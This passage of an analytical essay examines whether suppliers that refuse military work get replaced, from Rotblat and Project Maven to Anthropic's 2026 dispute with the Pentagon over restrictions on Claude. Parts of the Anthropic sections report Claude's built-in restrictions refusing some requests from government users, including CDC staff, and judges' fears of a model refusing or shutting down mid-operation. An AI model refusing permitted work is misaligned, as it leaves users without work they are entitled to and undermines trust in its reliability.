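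As with Polaris, the answer also depends on what the buyer wants to attack. A crude sensor may be good enough to find a lone tank in a desert. In a town full of buses and lorries, the munition is limited by how well it can tell a tank from other vehicles, and a better sensor may lead an army to use it there when it wouldn't have risked doing so before. That could spare civilians if the army would otherwise have shelled the town, or endanger them if it would otherwise have stayed away.

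Research of this kind may settle much of what a weapon can do, but whether a particular supplier has settled any of it depends on how hard the research is to reproduce. Galston's chemical was one of many, while Woodbury thought industry was two decades behind his laboratory. Suppliers also become easier to replace over time, as Draper had by 1969, because a working prototype shows competitors what to aim for.

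It also matters how much skill the remaining work takes. As a rough test, imagine giving the same research to two competent integrators. If their weapons would perform about equally well, the research has determined what the weapon can do and the remaining work is routine. For example, soldiers needed only straps and a launcher to arm a commercial robot, and it could still walk as well as before. If one integrator's weapon would be much better, some of its power comes from the integration, and refusing to do that work withholds part of what makes the weapon effective.

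The test's result is more complicated for the CIRUS reactor. Two countries with the same reactor could both make plutonium, but one might build a bomb while the other might spend forty years making medical isotopes. Research or equipment can determine what a recipient is able to do, but not what it will do. People who defend suppliers on the grounds that the recipient chooses freely are right about that choice, but the supplier has still decided how much harm it can do.

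If the manufacturer's engineers can easily fit the sensor, the munition will recognize targets 90% of the time whether or not the laboratory's staff help. To limit what the munition can do, the staff would have to withhold the improvement or sell the manufacturer a version that performs well only in uses the staff accept and that the engineers cannot easily alter. Such a version may not be possible for a sensor that recognizes objects in general.

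## Whether those who refuse are replaced, and how fast

Past refusals offer a rough test of the prediction that "someone else will do it." Customers have usually found somebody in the end. How long they took and what they lost are harder to establish, because the people best placed to know often have a reason to exaggerate or downplay the loss. People who see no point in refusing tend to assume that a good substitute is available, while people who admire refusals tend to assume that the customer will struggle.

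### Joseph Rotblat at Los Alamos

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on Christmas Eve 1944. He had joined the British team there early that year because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and he asked to leave when he learned the Germans had given up. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Unlike a partial refuser, he stopped bomb research altogether, and he later turned to medical physics. But he could not take back his earlier work in Liverpool, part of Britain's first research into whether a bomb was possible.

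The laboratory hardly needed to replace him. It employed thousands of people and tested a bomb less than seven months after he left, and there is no sign that his absence delayed the work. He could not set an example for his colleagues because he had agreed to tell them that he was leaving for personal reasons, as he recalled in a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. His influence came later, through the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discuss nuclear disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

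### Arms buyers who lose a supplier

Governments often have more trouble replacing a weapons supplier that refuses to sell than Los Alamos had replacing scientists. Defense One's *‘If We Don’t Sell Them Arms, Someone Else Will’ Is a Myth*, by researchers at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that buyers can switch suppliers, but with difficulty. Only one or two countries may make an advanced weapon, and they may agree not to sell it. A buyer that has used American equipment for decades has trained its mechanics and built its depots around it. If it switches, it has to set up a second support system alongside the first, and its forces may be less ready in the meantime. It may also find it harder to fight alongside American troops.

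Suppliers who refuse are sometimes replaced and sometimes not. When opposition in Congress blocked the sale of more American F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia in the 1980s, the Saudis bought Tornado jets from Britain. After Iran's revolution in 1979, the United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters. No other country made the parts, and Iran kept some of the aircraft flying by stripping others.

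The Stimson researchers give good reasons to expect switching to be costly, but they don't count how often buyers manage it or how long it takes. They also want the United States to attach more conditions to its sales, which is easier to defend if buyers can't readily go elsewhere. Their point about depots and training seems to apply to components as well as whole weapons. A manufacturer that has designed a munition around the laboratory's sensor may have to redesign part of the munition to use a rival's, even if it is just as good.

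### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied image-recognition technology. Thousands of its employees signed a protest letter in the spring of 2018, and some resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019 and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons.

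Google's refusal was partial. The company said it would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. TensorFlow, the free machine-learning software that Google had used for Maven, remained available to everyone, including the contractors who carried on with the project.

By December 2019 the press was reporting that Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over Google's part of the work. That was about eighteen months after Google's announcement, but less than a year after its contract ended. Other contractors had been working on Maven all along, so the project never stopped. Google's departure may have slowed it or made the early software worse, but no good public measure of either exists.

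Maven then grew far beyond drone footage. It became a permanent Pentagon programme in 2023, and military staff now use its software, the Maven Smart System, to combine intelligence from many sources and help choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for the system to almost $1.3 billion.

Google's refusal didn't last either. In February 2025 the company removed its weapons pledge from its principles. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. That December, Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new generative AI platform. Anyone estimating the effect of Google's refusal in 2018 would have had to allow for the company changing its mind.

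### What Anthropic supplied and what it refused

The public knows much more about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon than about Google's, because two courts have examined it. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms of use allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with it, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

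In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. It objected to the weapons use mainly over reliability, and to surveillance more on principle. Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life.

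The Pentagon argued that the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should limit what the military does. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them for permission if it needed an exception. A commander would understandably dislike that arrangement. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond its two restrictions.

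Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised them. He threatened that if Anthropic did not give way within three days, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat suggests that, despite his remark about other vendors, he probably didn't expect Claude to be easy to replace.

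Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The company received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

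Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Lin ruled in San Francisco that the first designation was unlawful. The Pentagon had relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not do either, because once the Pentagon has a Claude model, the company cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down, and a new version has to pass independent testing before anyone uses it. The government's lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden.

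The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its public criticism, and that this violated the constitutional protection of free speech. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it directly in the federal appeals court in Washington. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld it. Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Neomi Rao joined. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes their reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing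 what government users asked, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disputed whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

The majority took the danger to soldiers seriously. Reuters quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. The majority also held that weighing such risks was up to the President and Hegseth. The court had shown similar caution in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a history of the case, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon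 obtains AI during a war.

Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Her dissent concerned what counts as a supply chain risk under the 2018 law, which critics of the ruling have also focused on. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, even though Congress's own words showed that it had different threats in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk.

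On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

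The outcome will affect how much a company loses by refusing only some military work. In 2018, Google lost one contract and some goodwill. Anthropic says its designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, partly because other companies that work for the Pentagon had to stop using Claude in that work. A company that had never sold to the military could not have been removed from its supply chain. If the ruling stands, a company with reservations about one military use may decide it is safer to supply everything or nothing.

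### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Other companies briefly looked as if they might refuse too. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to keep the same limits as Anthropic, according to *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (Nolan, 2026). They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that he would push for similar limits. But xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses, and OpenAI signed its own agreement as Anthropic's deadline passed.

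Installing the replacements took much longer than signing contracts for them. Stone (2026) reported in April, in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, that generals were soon calling small defence start-ups, including one with 19 employees. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as substitutes on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By late August it had removed 90% of Anthropic's products, according to BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*.

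Michael gave the same 90% figure on 10 September and expected to finish by the end of the month. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he also said that all the work on Maven, where Palantir had built Claude into its software, had moved to other models "months ago". The figure had not changed in two weeks, so either the last tenth was hard to move or 90% was a rough estimate.

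On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean account of the BBC's story. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), which carried the story in Spanish, presents the move away from Claude in Maven as recent, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's account. He may have meant that most of Maven's users had switched, while the BBC's sources may have meant the removal of the last traces of Claude from the system. Either way, the whole replacement took a little over seven months from Hegseth's order.

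Officials say the military lost nothing by the change. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Both men have a stake in saying so, since Michael had pressed for Anthropic's removal and Palantir sells Maven to the Pentagon. Neither gave measurements. Their claims are still plausible because the leading AI models are close rivals and new versions appear every few months.

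One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government computers took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, where users could not build AI agents or connect the models to their email. Claude might have been almost as slow to use under the same restrictions, so the difference is not clear evidence of a large loss.

### Delay, and depending on one supplier

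Replacing Claude took seven months, but the Pentagon kept using it until the substitutes were ready. Anthropic had promised to help with a smooth handover and to keep its models available for as long as necessary. By the earlier delay calculation, the munition would have lost almost none of its months of use.

An immediate withdrawal might have had a larger effect. Michael said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, and the Pentagon was still testing replacements in June. If Anthropic had cut off Claude at the end of February, some classified systems might have had no comparable model for months. Whether that would have been good depends on what the military was using Claude for. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic supported that work and objected to only two other uses, so it had no reason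 to want to interrupt it.

Anthropic may not have been free to create one. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the transition, and Hegseth had already raised the possibility of forcing it to supply Claude. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government can coerce a supplier it needs.

The dispute also made later refusals less powerful, because the Pentagon learned from it not to depend on one supplier. The Pentagon now uses several companies' models and says it wants to keep doing so because the leading model changes so often. If one of those companies objects to a use next year, the Pentagon can shift the work to another much faster than it moved away from Claude. Michael thought the Pentagon should have had several suppliers regardless of the dispute, so it might have made the change eventually. But the start-ups Stone interviewed had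 noticed a sudden increase in interest.

The replacement was also less complete than the ban suggested. In April Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, started using it that month. She took this as a sign that officials did not really regard the company as a saboteur. Officials may also have been more willing to overlook the dispute when Anthropic offered something they could not easily get elsewhere. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that Michael still publicly reaffirmed the blacklist after Lin's ruling.

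### Limits in a contract and limits in a model

The two courts described Anthropic's restrictions on Claude differently. Lin found that the terms of use limited the Pentagon only by contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce its ban on autonomous warfare. The appeals court's majority emphasized restrictions built into the model.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model's training can lead it to decline a task even though nobody at the company can interfere with it. Anthropic trains its models to behave in line with human values, and Claude Gov keeps some of the commercial version's protections. The clearest example in Lin's order comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency. In 2025 its staff were using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of their prompts. Anthropic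 worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

Lin's findings are a good answer to the fear that Anthropic would sabotage an operation, but a weaker one to the majority's fear that a model might refuse an order at the wrong moment, which could happen without any action by the company. Testing before use can reduce that danger but probably can't remove it, because nobody can test every situation a soldier might face. But every company trains its models to decline some requests, so this danger is a reason for caution about all of them.

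Like Canada's condition on the CIRUS reactor, a contractual limit works only if the recipient keeps its promise. But the Pentagon, unlike India, openly rejected the limit, so the disagreement was at least visible before anyone built a weapon. A limit trained into the model doesn't depend on a promise, but a firmer limit gives a military customer more reason to call the model unreliable and buy another. The Pentagon decided to replace Claude, and neither kind of limit could restrict what it did with a different model.

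At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges thought the Pentagon could therefore reasonably keep Anthropic out of its systems. Anthropic had given much the same reason for refusing to let Claude control weapons without a human in charge.

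### The use that Anthropic refused

OpenAI, Google and xAI replaced Anthropic in work that it had been willing to do. There is no public evidence on whether anyone has replaced it in the work it refused. Nolan reports that the Pentagon has said it has no intention of removing humans from decisions about targets. If that is true, the Pentagon had no autonomous weapon project for Claude to work on, and the refusal delayed nothing. If the Pentagon does have such a project, it is probably secret, and outsiders can't tell how long the refusal delayed it.

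A replacement company's agreement to allow all lawful uses lets the Pentagon try its model in an autonomous weapon where the law permits, but is not evidence that the Pentagon has done so. OpenAI's cloud-only models would be hard to use in a weapon that has to work without a connection. The Pentagon could also build autonomous weapons with smaller, specialized software that has little to do with chatbots, and would then not need any of these companies.

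The dispute did not test Anthropic's claim about reliability either, because the judges had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully, not how often Claude would misidentify a target. The Pentagon did not accept the offer of joint research, so nobody knows whether that research would have made autonomous weapons safer, brought them into service sooner, or both.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons will also weaken as its models improve. The company doesn't need a military contract to make its models more reliable, because civilian customers want reliability too. If it publishes the methods, the companies that replaced it at the Pentagon can use them.
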